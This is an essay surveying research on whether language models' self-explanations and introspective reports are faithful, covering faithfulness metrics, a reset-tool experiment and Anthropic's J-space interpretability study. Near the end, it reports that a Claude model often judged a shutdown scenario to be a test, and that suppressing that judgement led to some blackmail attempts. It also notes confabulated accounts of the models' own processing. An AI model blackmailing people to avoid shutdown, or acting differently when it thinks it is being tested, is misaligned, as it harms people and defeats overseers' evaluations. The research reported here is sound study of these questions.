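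Asking a model to explain a decision can change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that it affects how often models answer correctly. A hospital that tests a diagnostic model with explanations turned on, but uses it with them turned off, may therefore be testing a somewhat different process from the one it uses. This is a problem when one prompt asks for both an answer and a reason. It matters less when the request comes after the answer, because the answer is already fixed. Written reasoning is meant to influence the answer, so that influence is not a flaw.

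Models also tend to agree with users and flatter them, so their false explanations tend to be ones the user suggests or wants to hear. If a rejected borrower asks "Was it my debts?", the model may say yes even if debts played no part in the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that hallucination and bias can produce coherent but misleading reasons, and they cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

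Herrewijnen and colleagues also make an argument that weakens the sceptical case. A common test of an explanation is to delete the words it cites and see whether the answer changes. They consider such tests unreliable for language models, which may change an answer because a comma was removed, or keep calling a review negative after every emotional word has been removed. They say an unchanged answer can count against the explanation, but it is weak evidence that the explanation was false. A model that says it relied on the word "awful" may have done so in the original review and turned to other clues only after the word was deleted.

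They recommend treating explanations as arguments for people to assess, and designing them to be useful as well as faithful. That works when a reader can check the argument independently. A doctor can look at a scan for the shadow described in a model's explanation, whether or not the shadow influenced the model. A regulator who wants to know why a model turned someone down for a loan can't check the explanation this way, because the question is about the model itself.

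### A reset button that resets nothing

It is easier to test whether wording alone can change a model's reports about itself. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, March 2026) tested this with four commercial models: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Szeider calls a report semantically invariant if it stays the same when the wording around the model changes but the model's functional state does not. By "functional state" he means the state of the task, and he did not measure activations.

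The models had to submit data through a software tool that rejected every submission and gave a new reason each time. Nobody told them the task was impossible. Each time they used a tool, they had to write a short label for their "current processing state" and rate how unpleasant it was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

In the treatment runs, the models had a second tool that supposedly cleared internal caches and returned the system to a neutral state. Its description recommended using it when they noticed "elevated processing strain". The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control runs, the second tool checked the system's status and reported that everything was working. Szeider ran each model ten times in each condition, with about 50 tool calls per run.

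Right after a model used the reset tool, its distress rating fell by 1.17 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.95 to 1.39.

| Model | Change after reset tool | Change after status tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

The difference between the two tools was clear for Opus, weaker for Gemini, borderline for Grok and not statistically significant for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's average rating was only about 2 before a reset, so it had little room to fall. In a follow-up, Szeider kept the soothing description but made the returned message neutral. Ratings still fell by an average of 1.29 points, so the description alone was enough to lower them. The soothing message with a more neutral description had less effect on Opus and Grok, none on GPT-5.1, and about the same effect on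 Gemini.

The drops in ratings are harder to interpret because the models chose when to use the tools. If they used the reset tool when their ratings were unusually high, the ratings would probably have fallen afterwards anyway. Szeider answers that the models also chose when to use the status tool, and ratings fell less after it. But only the reset tool's description told models to use it when they were under strain, which weakens this comparison.

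Changes over whole runs avoid this problem. GPT-5.1 used the two tools about equally often (13.0% and 12.6% of its calls), but its average rating rose by 0.47 points from the start to the end of a run with the reset tool and by 1.74 with the status tool. The other models' ratings also rose less with the reset tool, though for Gemini the difference was small (0.62 against 0.75). With ten runs per condition, this is modest evidence, but it suggests that the framing mattered.

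The models' own words barely changed after a reset. Szeider sorted the labels into positive, negative and neutral, and the positive share rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, which could easily be chance. He also gives examples of larger shifts, such as Opus going from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic". The experiment is therefore better evidence about numerical ratings than about verbal descriptions.

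It also leaves open what the ratings measured. Szeider offers two readings. The model's internal state may have stayed the same while it wrote what fitted a story about relief. Or the description may have changed the activations, and the model may have reported that change in its rating. He compares the second possibility to a patient who truthfully reports less pain after taking a sugar pill. The model's report would then be grounded, and it would be a mistake to call it unfaithful just because the task had not changed, since the question in the original prompt was about the model's processing state, not its progress.

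One condition comes closer to ruling out that defence. Szeider told the models that language about strain and baselines was cosmetic, and that their ratings should reflect only whether submissions were succeeding. No submission succeeded, so a reset gave them no reason to lower their ratings. After resets, Grok's ratings still fell by 1.12 points and Gemini's by 2.41, although one unusual run inflated Gemini's figure and a simple average over its resets gives 1.71. Opus stopped using the reset tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a useful estimate. So at least two models gave ratings that did not follow the definition they were given. Some change in their activations may still have caused the lower ratings, but a user relying on them to monitor progress would have been misled.

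### Available information and used information

The imitation argument shows that a model can learn to rationalise, but not that every report is a rationalisation. Someone who has read thousands of weather reports can write a convincing one without looking outside, but can also look outside. Similarly, training on human text can enable a model to write convincing explanations without drawing on its internal state, but doesn't prevent it from drawing on that state.

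Herrewijnen and colleagues' remaining claim is that models lack access to the process behind their outputs. If that were literally true, models' explanations could not be reports of that process. They support the claim by pointing out that models generate explanations by the same process as predictions. But that process can draw on activations from the positions where the model was working out its answer. This access is limited, because anything the network computes only in its last layers is available only to the last layers of later steps. The model still has more access than an outside observer who can read the conversation but not the activations.

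The sceptic can reply that available information may go unused, as it did in the word pair experiment. The students remembered the pairs and could have mentioned them, but they talked about their mothers and the box. A network might likewise hold a trace of the applicants' order and still write about experience, because nothing in its training made the trace useful for predicting explanations.

The sceptic can also apply Nisbett and Wilson's test by checking whether the model explains itself better than an observer who has only the conversation. Passing would be good evidence of privileged access, but failing would prove less, because an observer can sometimes guess correctly what the model is in fact reporting. A bystander can say that a driver stopped because the light was red, and the driver may still know it first-hand.

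Nisbett and Wilson doubt only people's reports of the processes that produce their judgements and behaviour. They accept that people know more than observers do about their own sensations, plans and focus of attention. If networks are similar, a model might be right about which word it is planning to write but wrong about why it chose that word. A sceptic could reject this comparison, since models also learned to talk about sensations and plans by imitating people who had them. Still, the human experiments support doubts about explanations of past decisions much more than doubts about reports of present states.

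## The case that some reports can be trusted after testing

Someone can accept all the evidence against explanations of past decisions and still trust a model's answer to a narrower question, if answers of that kind have passed a test. On this view, the test justifies trusting only that kind of report from that model, and sometimes only part of a reply. When Lindsey added a vector for text in capital letters to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1, the model replied that it noticed something to do with loudness or shouting, and that it seemed overly intense. Lindsey counts the noticing and the naming as verified, but treats "overly intense" as possible embellishment because nothing in the experiment could confirm it.

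### Nothing to check the report against

An explanation such as "I rejected the loan because of the debts" can't be checked as easily as a prediction such as "The pile will fall off the table", which anyone can check by waiting. Engineers can record every activation behind the decision, but activations are lists of numbers, and any translation of them into reasons may itself be wrong. Asking people to mark the words that ought to have decided a case doesn't help either, because their labels show how a person would decide it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore warn that scoring explanations against such labels rewards plausibility.

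Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, point out that a measure of grounding taken from inside the network also can't be validated without a setting in which the truth is known. They built one using a design from earlier work by Plunkett and others. They trained a model to choose between pairs of products for fictitious characters, each with five randomly drawn preference weights, such as how much a hotel's noise level or distance from the centre matters. The training data contained only choices. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to state the five weights and compared its answer with the weights that best fitted its choices. The model couldn't work out the weights from common sense, because they were random, or from its earlier answers, because it could no longer see those. A weighted sum of five preferences is much simpler than the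 reasons behind a medical or legal decision, and Atkinson and colleagues leave open whether their results extend that far.

An easier approach is to change the input and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that such tests compare a model's outputs only with one another. A model can pass merely by being consistent, and a pass is provisional because an untried edit might expose an inconsistency. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing an input changes the answer, the model's reasoning does depend on that input in that context, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects this. The paper adds that looking inside the model can also fail, since one well-known method for finding what a model takes to be true often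 picked up unrelated features instead.

Changing the postcode on a loan application can show that the postcode affected the network's decision, but it can't show which internal state carried that information or whether the explanation drew on that state. To find that out, researchers have to change the state itself.

### Changing the state

Under the causal standard, changing the state must change the report. Write $S$ for the state and $R$ for the state named in the report, and let $\mathrm{do}(S=s)$ mean that researchers set the state to $s$ themselves. The quantity of interest is

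$$P(R = s \mid \mathrm{do}(S = s))$$

The score should be high for every value $s$ tested, because a model that always gives the same answer will score well for one value and badly for the rest.

Lindsey calls this dependence grounding and makes it one of four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness. Another is accuracy, which a model fails if it claims to know a fact that it doesn't know. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, give a human example of a report that is accurate but not grounded. A person may correctly say that they are judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, but only because they once read that people generally do this. They would have said the same if they had been judging it some other way.

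Lindsey's third criterion, internality, requires the state to influence the report inside the network and not through text the model has already written. A model might infer from its own strange replies earlier in a conversation that a user has tricked it into ignoring its rules. The inference may be correct and useful, but anyone reading the conversation could make it.

The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to pin down. Lindsey requires the network to represent the fact that it is in a state before or while it reports that state. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that push a model towards the word "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer the question, and the push then makes the next word "love". The report is accurate, and the state caused it by an internal route, but the network had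 not represented the fact that it was thinking about love before the word came out. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments don't directly demonstrate this kind of representation. He tests for it indirectly by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. A push towards "love" does not by itself produce the word "yes", so some further step has to connect the two.

Researchers have begun to use the criteria as a checklist. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), for example, tests grounding by injecting a disturbance at different positions in the text and checking whether the model's reported position changes to match.

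A report can change when researchers intervene on a model's internal state and still not depend on that state. If they train a model to take more risks and it then describes itself as a risk-taker, the training may have changed its choices and its self-description separately, so that the self-description doesn't come from the choices. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing. They originally thought Lindsey's yes-or-no question avoided this problem, since a vector for capital letters is unrelated to the idea of having received an injection.

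A commenter on Morris and Plunkett's post disagreed and asked readers to imagine a playwright who has bet on working the word "aardvark" into a play. When a surgeon in the play stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything, the playwright has the patient say "yes" because that makes it easy to mention an aardvark next. Similarly, an injected concept might make a model more likely to say "yes" because that lets it mention the concept, even if it doesn't recognize the injection. Lindsey ran a quick follow-up in which a "no" gave the model an equal opportunity to bring up a concept, and the results were similar. But Morris and Plunkett added a note to their post conceding that the test might not be immune to this problem.

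Testing only altered states is also risky, because a model might detect the alteration without being able to read its ordinary states. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore score reports on both natural and replaced values of a signal. They use signals as small as the activity of one artificial neuron, which they can measure and replace exactly. If a model reports natural values well and replaced values badly, they diagnose causal bypass, in the slightly different sense that the report relies on something that merely tends to accompany the signal. If it does the reverse, they diagnose anomaly detection. They accept a report as faithful only when the model does well on both.

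### Predicting what the model will do next

The predictive standard tests an explanation against the model's other answers, without examining its internal state. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) ask whether an explanation lets a person work out how the model will answer other questions, which they call counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. GPT-4 said it was hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries rarely eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly was hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

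Chen and colleagues measure precision over the set $C^*$ of changed questions for which the explanation implies some answer:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')]$$

Here $h(x')$ is the answer the reader infers for the changed question $x'$, and $o(x')$ is the model's actual answer. The sum counts the matches. A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions in $C^*$ differ more from one another, so an explanation can't score well by covering almost nothing.

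High precision can be misleading, because readers may predict correctly from what they already know about the subject. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises this as a general problem with such tests. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, deal with much of it by having a second model make each prediction twice, once with the explanation and once without. They then compute

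$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the share of correct predictions and NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If predictions are right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the explanations have removed a quarter of the errors, and NSG is 0.25. A negative value means that the explanations made the predictions worse.

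The result depends heavily on which changed inputs the researchers choose. Changing one detail at a time can miss the way details combine, and inserting random words produces questions that nobody would ask. Inputs that differ too much test something else. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to explain why the hummingbird is heavier. Predicting whether the model would judge a pea to weigh the same as a dollar bill also requires the model's estimate of the bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't include. Mayne and colleagues instead take real records, such as patient profiles, and pair each with others that differ in at most two features.

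A good score on this test can't establish that a report is grounded. The bank's model that always writes "I relied mainly on income" would help people predict its decisions if income usually did decide them. Atkinson and colleagues call a model that gives accurate reports through an ungrounded mechanism a "correct confabulator". A grounded report can also score badly. A plan in a model's activations might cause it to report truthfully that it is about to write "rabbit", but this report wouldn't help anyone predict how the model will answer a different prompt.

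The right standard depends on how the report will be used. A bank that needs to know how its model will treat the next thousand applicants can use a correct confabulator, as long as the applicants resemble those in the test. An investigator who suspects that something unusual happened in one case needs a report that would have been different if something unusual had happened. Morris and Plunkett similarly argue that training can't supply a stored description for every situation a model might meet, whereas a report based on the model's current state could stay accurate in situations nobody anticipated.

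### Stricter requirements

Researchers disagree about what a report must satisfy to count as introspection. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition, under which the report need only describe an internal state accurately through a causal process linking the two. Their example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. A model wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low.

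In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think this counts too many reports as introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person can now correctly report that they have a fever, and the fever caused the reading that led to the report. But they have not introspected, because anyone in the room could have learned about the fever the same way.

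Song and colleagues tested four models on their own version of the elephant task. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. Song and colleagues conclude that introspection should require privileged access, meaning that the model's process must be more reliable than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. If a third party could match the model only by analyzing its activations with more computation, the model would still meet this requirement.

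Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, use a stricter version that doesn't consider how much computation is used. The model must be able to get the information from its internal states, while an observer who has only its input and output texts must be unable to recover it reliably. They compare this to hunger, which people feel directly and others have to infer from their faces or words.

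Both definitions leave open what the outsider may see. In the experiments with fictitious characters, an outsider can't tell from one conversation how much a character dislikes noise, but can estimate it quite well by giving the model a series of choices. The researchers get their own figures this way, from 16 decisions for each character.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even privileged access is not enough for introspection. A language model uses its hidden states for everything it does, including classifying a film review as positive, which nobody calls introspection. They also require second-order computation, meaning that the network must represent something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

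Singh and colleagues compare language models to computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values stored in its memory. If a variable holds the number 7, the program can add 2 to it. A reflective program can also obtain a description of the variable, such as that it exists, its type and its current value, and act on that description. Every language model uses its hidden states as an ordinary program uses its variables. Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model can also obtain something like a description of those states and act on it.

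Correct reports alone can't show that a model monitors itself. Suppose that tampering makes a list of activations unusually large overall, and that a simple rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size passes a threshold. The rule would be accurate and grounded, and it would have access to something an outsider lacks, but it would be no more a self-monitor than a thermostat is. Singh and colleagues suggest looking at cases where the cue appears without what it supposedly indicates, such as large activations with no tampering. They would also check whether the signal generalises across different kinds of abnormality and whether later steps use it, perhaps by making the model hedge its answer. They concede that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

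Their requirement comes from one family of philosophical views. David Armstrong and William Lycan described introspection as an inner sense that scans the mind's own states, and David Rosenthal described it as having higher-order thoughts about them. Other accounts are easier to satisfy. Peter Carruthers holds that people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others. On that view, the model that infers from its own strange replies that someone tricked it is doing roughly what people do, although it fails Lindsey's test of internality. Alex Byrne holds that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. A model asked whether it believes that Austin is the capital of Texas could do this by working out what the capital is, without representing any belief as a belief. This procedure has no obvious use in explaining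 why a model rejected a loan.

The second-order requirement looks too strong as a condition for trusting a report. If the threshold rule reliably detects tampering in every condition where people intend to use it, they can rely on its output whether or not it amounts to introspection. The requirement matters when conditions change, because a detector tied to one cue will fail when that cue is absent. A report may also be trustworthy without privileged access, but if an outsider could have matched it, it gives people little that they couldn't have learned without asking the model.

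### An invented example

Suppose a company uses a model to sort customer complaints, and researchers have found a pattern in its activations that marks each complaint as urgent or routine. Switching the pattern almost always sends the complaint to the other queue. The researchers take 100 complaints, half of which the model classifies as urgent. Before the model sorts each one, they ask whether it considers the complaint urgent.

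The model's answer matches the pattern in 90 of the 100 cases, and an outsider who sees only the prompt guesses the pattern correctly in 85. When the researchers repeat all 100 runs with the pattern switched, the model's answer matches the switched pattern in 20.

The 90 measures the accuracy of the answers, and the true rate plausibly lies between about 83% and 94%. That is enough to treat the answers as a fairly good record of the model's judgements on complaints like these, but not to tell where the answers come from. A complaint about a gas leak is obviously urgent, so a model could answer "urgent" by rereading the complaint, without drawing on its own judgement.

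The outsider's score of 85 shows how well such rereading can work. The model's lead of five cases is too small to establish privileged access. Even if the model was right on every complaint the outsider got right, and on five more, luck alone would give one side or the other all five of the complaints on which they differed one time in sixteen.

The totals also leave out the most useful evidence, which is how the model did on the 15 complaints that the outsider got wrong. The model could have been right on as few as five of them, if all ten of its errors fell there, or on all 15, if its errors all fell elsewhere. In the second case, it would very probably have had information that this outsider lacked, so neither total rules out grounding.

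The 20 apparent successes are weak evidence for grounding. Even without any switching, the answer disagreed with the pattern in 10 cases out of 100, so ordinary errors would produce about 10 of the 20. The remaining effect, roughly 10 in 100, is barely distinguishable from chance, and some of it could be causal bypassing.

The switch changed the queue in almost every run, so the low figure does not mean that the switch failed, as it might have if the network held a second copy of the judgement elsewhere. The answers mostly depend on something other than the state that decides where the complaint goes. Tang and colleagues would classify this as causal bypass. If the model had instead scored 60 on untouched complaints and 90 on switched ones, they would have suspected that it was detecting the interference.

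If a software update made the model treat any complaint written in capital letters as routine, even one about a gas leak, its judgement would differ from what the text suggests, much as it did in the switched runs. If the answers followed the same pattern as in those runs, the model would report its real judgement of those gas leaks about one time in five and otherwise say that it considered them urgent. A manager could still use the answers for a rough weekly count of urgent complaints, as long as the complaints stay similar and the model stays the same, but the answers would not be a reliable way for an auditor to find complaints that the model has misjudged.

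## Do the states behind speech also do the reasoning?

Bengio's hope depends on one small state feeding both a network's reasoning and its speech. His equations connect that state to speech but let the agent act on anything else in the network. Ordinary language models aren't built around such a state, but we can still ask whether they reason with the states they can talk about. A report drawn from those states can describe the reasoning only if the reasoning uses them. Otherwise, even a perfectly accurate report of them will describe something that played no part in the answer.

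The main test so far comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which studied four Claude models, mostly Sonnet 4.5. The researchers first looked for directions in the activations that make a model more likely to say particular words. They then checked whether changing those directions also changes reasoning in which the words never appear.

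### The Jacobian lens

A slight change to one number in the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, passes through the remaining layers and alters the final layer's numbers, both at that position and, through attention, at later ones. For very small changes, the effect is proportional to the change. The Jacobian is a table of partial derivatives that shows how much each number in the final layer changes per unit of change in each number at layer $\ell$.

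Gurnee and colleagues computed these tables for 1,000 prompts resembling the text models train on. They averaged over the prompts, over the starting positions $t$, and over every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by that matrix and then apply the model's own last step:

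$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the list, $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

Averaging across texts separates a general tendency to say a word from effects that depend on one prompt. Suppose a nudge towards the idea of a spider raises the score for "spider" by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 in three texts. The first text is a question about legs, so the nudge also raises the score for "eight" by 0.6, but it has no effect on "eight" in the other two. The averages are 0.5 for "spider" and 0.2 for "eight". With a thousand varied texts, the average for "eight" would be much smaller.

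An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to the middle layers. It works well near the end of the network but often produces nonsense earlier, because different layers can represent things differently. The tuned lens trains a map from each layer to the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip the intermediate steps and show the answer.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the difference between two ways of reading a model's activations in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of commentaries that Anthropic invited. A map trained to predict the model's output learns what usually follows from an idea, including conclusions the model has yet to reach. A tiny change to an activation is too small to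 set off that further processing, so its effects show what the activation holds now.

Each token has its own direction at each layer, which Gurnee and colleagues call its J-lens vector. A vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation contains numbers, so some combination of these vectors could reproduce almost any activation. The J-space therefore includes only sums of a few of them, with no negative amounts:

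$$h_J = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

$S$ is the small set of tokens used, and $v_i$ is the J-lens vector for token $i$. The researchers usually set the limit $k$ at 25 or lower, because about 25 vectors are active above chance at a time. The J-space part of an activation is the sum of this kind that is closest to it, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting that sum. The J-space part never explains more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explain.

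The lens gives readable words only from about a third of the way through the layers. In the last few layers, it mostly shows the token the model is about to write.

### From spider to ant

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". It first has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the middle layers, the lens lists "spider". That entry could still be a by-product of reasoning that happens elsewhere. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary, compares such a by-product to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

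To rule this out, the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant". They measured how much of each J-lens vector the activation contained, $a$ for "spider" and $b$ for "ant", and exchanged the two amounts:

$$h' = h + (a-b)\,(v_{\text{ant}} - v_{\text{spider}})$$

If the activation held five units of "spider" and one of "ant", the edited version would hold one unit of "spider" and five of "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors would stay the same. The researchers made this edit at every token position, and the model then answered "6", the number of legs on an ant.

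The later layers, which retrieve the number of legs, evidently took the animal from the edited directions. Alternatively, the vector for "ant" may already have pointed slightly towards "6", so that the edit itself supplied the answer. In that case, swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth in the network as swapping "8" for "6". Over a larger set of questions, however, swaps of the intermediate concept typically took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

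Across 50 two-step questions, swapping a concept for a random one from the same category made the new answer the model's first choice in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swaps also changed plans and choices. Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet with "the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of the line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also determined the word before it. In another test, the model saw a series of choices between A and B and learned whether the last one had made it happy or sad. Before it answered, the lens showed words for repeating the choice in the happy case and for switching in the sad case. Exchanging these states between the two cases reversed the model's choice in both.

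If several kinds of reasoning use the same state, one edit should redirect them all. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. A larger test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each category. The swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It failed most often when the original concept had been weak along its J-lens vector, as it was for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the tokens for those numbers.

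### The small part of a concept that matters

These swaps show that the J-space can influence an answer, but not that it matters more than the rest of the activation. To test that, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of concepts without using the lens and split each one into two parts.

To test reports, the researchers asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They computed a vector for each concept by taking the model's activations just before it answered the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of this vector, a sum of at most 16 J-lens vectors, accounted for only 6 to 7% of its variance. The researchers then swapped one concept for another using either the J-space part or the remainder.

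To test reasoning, the researchers used 90 two-step questions. They built the vector for each unspoken intermediate concept, such as China, from other prompts that implied it in different ways. The J-space part of these vectors accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of the variance.

| Test | What counted as success | Swapping the J-space part | Swapping the remainder | Swapping the remainder with the J-space held fixed |
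|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | New item among the five likeliest outputs | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions | New answer ranked first | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The last column helps explain the 28%. Changing the remainder could cause later layers to write the new concept back into the J-space, which would then redirect the answer. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values at their original levels, most of the effect disappeared, so the remainder affected the answer mainly through the J-space.

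The naming test might understate what the remainder usually does, because the researchers made both edits the same size, and the remainder is normally much larger. Variance grows with the square of length, so a part holding 93% of the variance is about 3.6 times as long as one holding 7%.

A second experiment on reports largely answers this objection. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added a J-lens vector to the activations while it read this message. They also started the model's reply for it with a claim that it had detected a thought, so the experiment tested whether the model could name the implanted thought, but not whether it could detect one unprompted.

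The model named the injected concept in most trials. When the researchers injected "lightning", the word appeared where the model was supposed to name the thought, not at the start of the reply. Injecting the J-space part of a concept worked nearly as well as injecting the pure J-lens vector. Injecting the remainder produced few correct names, even at several times the strength.

The researchers also traced part of the route from state to report. Each attention layer contains many units called heads, and about 1% of the heads in the middle layers carried J-space content especially strongly and faithfully. Switching off these heads cut the rate of correct reports of injected concepts from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads from the same layers did not reduce it.

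Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a judgement in the J-space affects behaviour. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which an AI email assistant finds out that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When they removed the J-lens directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

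This is weaker evidence than the swaps. As Nanda points out, removing the directions may only have stopped the model from writing words such as "test". What a model writes influences what it writes next, so the effect could have come through the text rather than through a judgement the model didn't write down.

### Spanish passages and line breaks

A model does many things well without using the J-space, even when they depend on information that it can put there. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish that never named the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read the question.

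Researchers swapped the J-space label for a Spanish passage from Spanish to French. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it, even though the swapped label matched that sentence. Across eight passages, the model's reports and inferences matched the swapped-in language on essentially every trial, while its ability to continue the text and detect the inserted sentence was largely unaffected.

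"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, so its presence did not show that the model was using it. If asked why it had continued in Spanish, the model might reply that it had recognised the language and therefore continued in it. The claim about recognising the language would match a state in the J-space, but the "therefore" would be wrong if it referred to that state, because changing the state did not affect the continuation.

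Line lengths gave a different pattern. To continue a passage with lines of roughly equal width, a model has to track how many characters it has written. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, the lens showed almost no numbers, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. But when the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared. In one case the model answered "46" before the swap and "65" after it. When asked for the first letter of the count, it answered "F" before the swap and "S" after it.

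The same happened with grammar. When the researchers asked for the next word of a text that called for an adjective, the model supplied one, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they first asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" did appear while the model read the same text. The question determined what entered the J-space, although the model followed the grammar either way.

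### Why explanations of automatic work need reconstruction

Gurnee and colleagues call processing "automatic" when it doesn't depend on the J-space. Such processing is hard for a model to report because the model's reports do depend on the J-space. Any information that wasn't already there has to enter the J-space after someone asks about the processing, or at least because they asked.

For a simple fact, such as the length of a line, this may be harmless. The model may copy the count it was already keeping, in which case the report comes from the state that controls the line breaks. Or it may count again from the text, as an outside observer would. The swaps don't show which happens, because they change the number only after it has entered the J-space. In related work that Gurnee and colleagues discuss, Bogdan and Lindsey found that a model can represent the same fact about a person in different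 formats, depending on whether the text is currently discussing that person or did so earlier. Only the format for the current person is available when someone asks directly.

An explanation must also connect the fact to the behaviour. A model can report "I started a new line because this one had reached 46 characters" only if it has access to both the number and the fact that the number caused the break. If the process that used the number never entered the J-space, the model has to supply the "because" from general knowledge. That explanation would probably be right, since text commonly wraps at a certain width. Claude 3.5 Haiku also relied on general knowledge when it described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, and that description was wrong.

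Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of global workspace theory, suspect a similar limit. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they argue that people are capable of real introspection, but largely only in slow, step-by-step thought. They compare Haiku's explanation with choice blindness, in which people give reasons for choices they never made, but add that nobody has yet documented such a gap well enough for the J-space.

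An example from Gurnee and colleagues suggests which parts of its reasoning a model might be able to report. While Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, then 42, then 49 reached the top of the lens's list in successively later layers. A model could in principle report these intermediate results truthfully, because they are in the J-space. But it might have to make up an account of how it added 4 and 17 if that step happened outside the J-space. This would match Nisbett and Wilson's distinction for people, who know more about the contents of their minds than about the processes that produce them. It remains a prediction, because the lens shows which results appear but not how the model explains them.

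### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues used fourteen tasks to test which of Sonnet 4.5's abilities depend on the J-space as a whole. They removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token position across a band of layers, and varied the number of layers in the band. They kept the directions for any word already among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would not simply stop the model from speaking.

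The model's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero under the heaviest removal. It became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising, writing sonnets, completing analogies and decoding a simple cipher. But it could still judge whether a review was positive, recognise ungrammatical sentences, pick the odd one out, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before.

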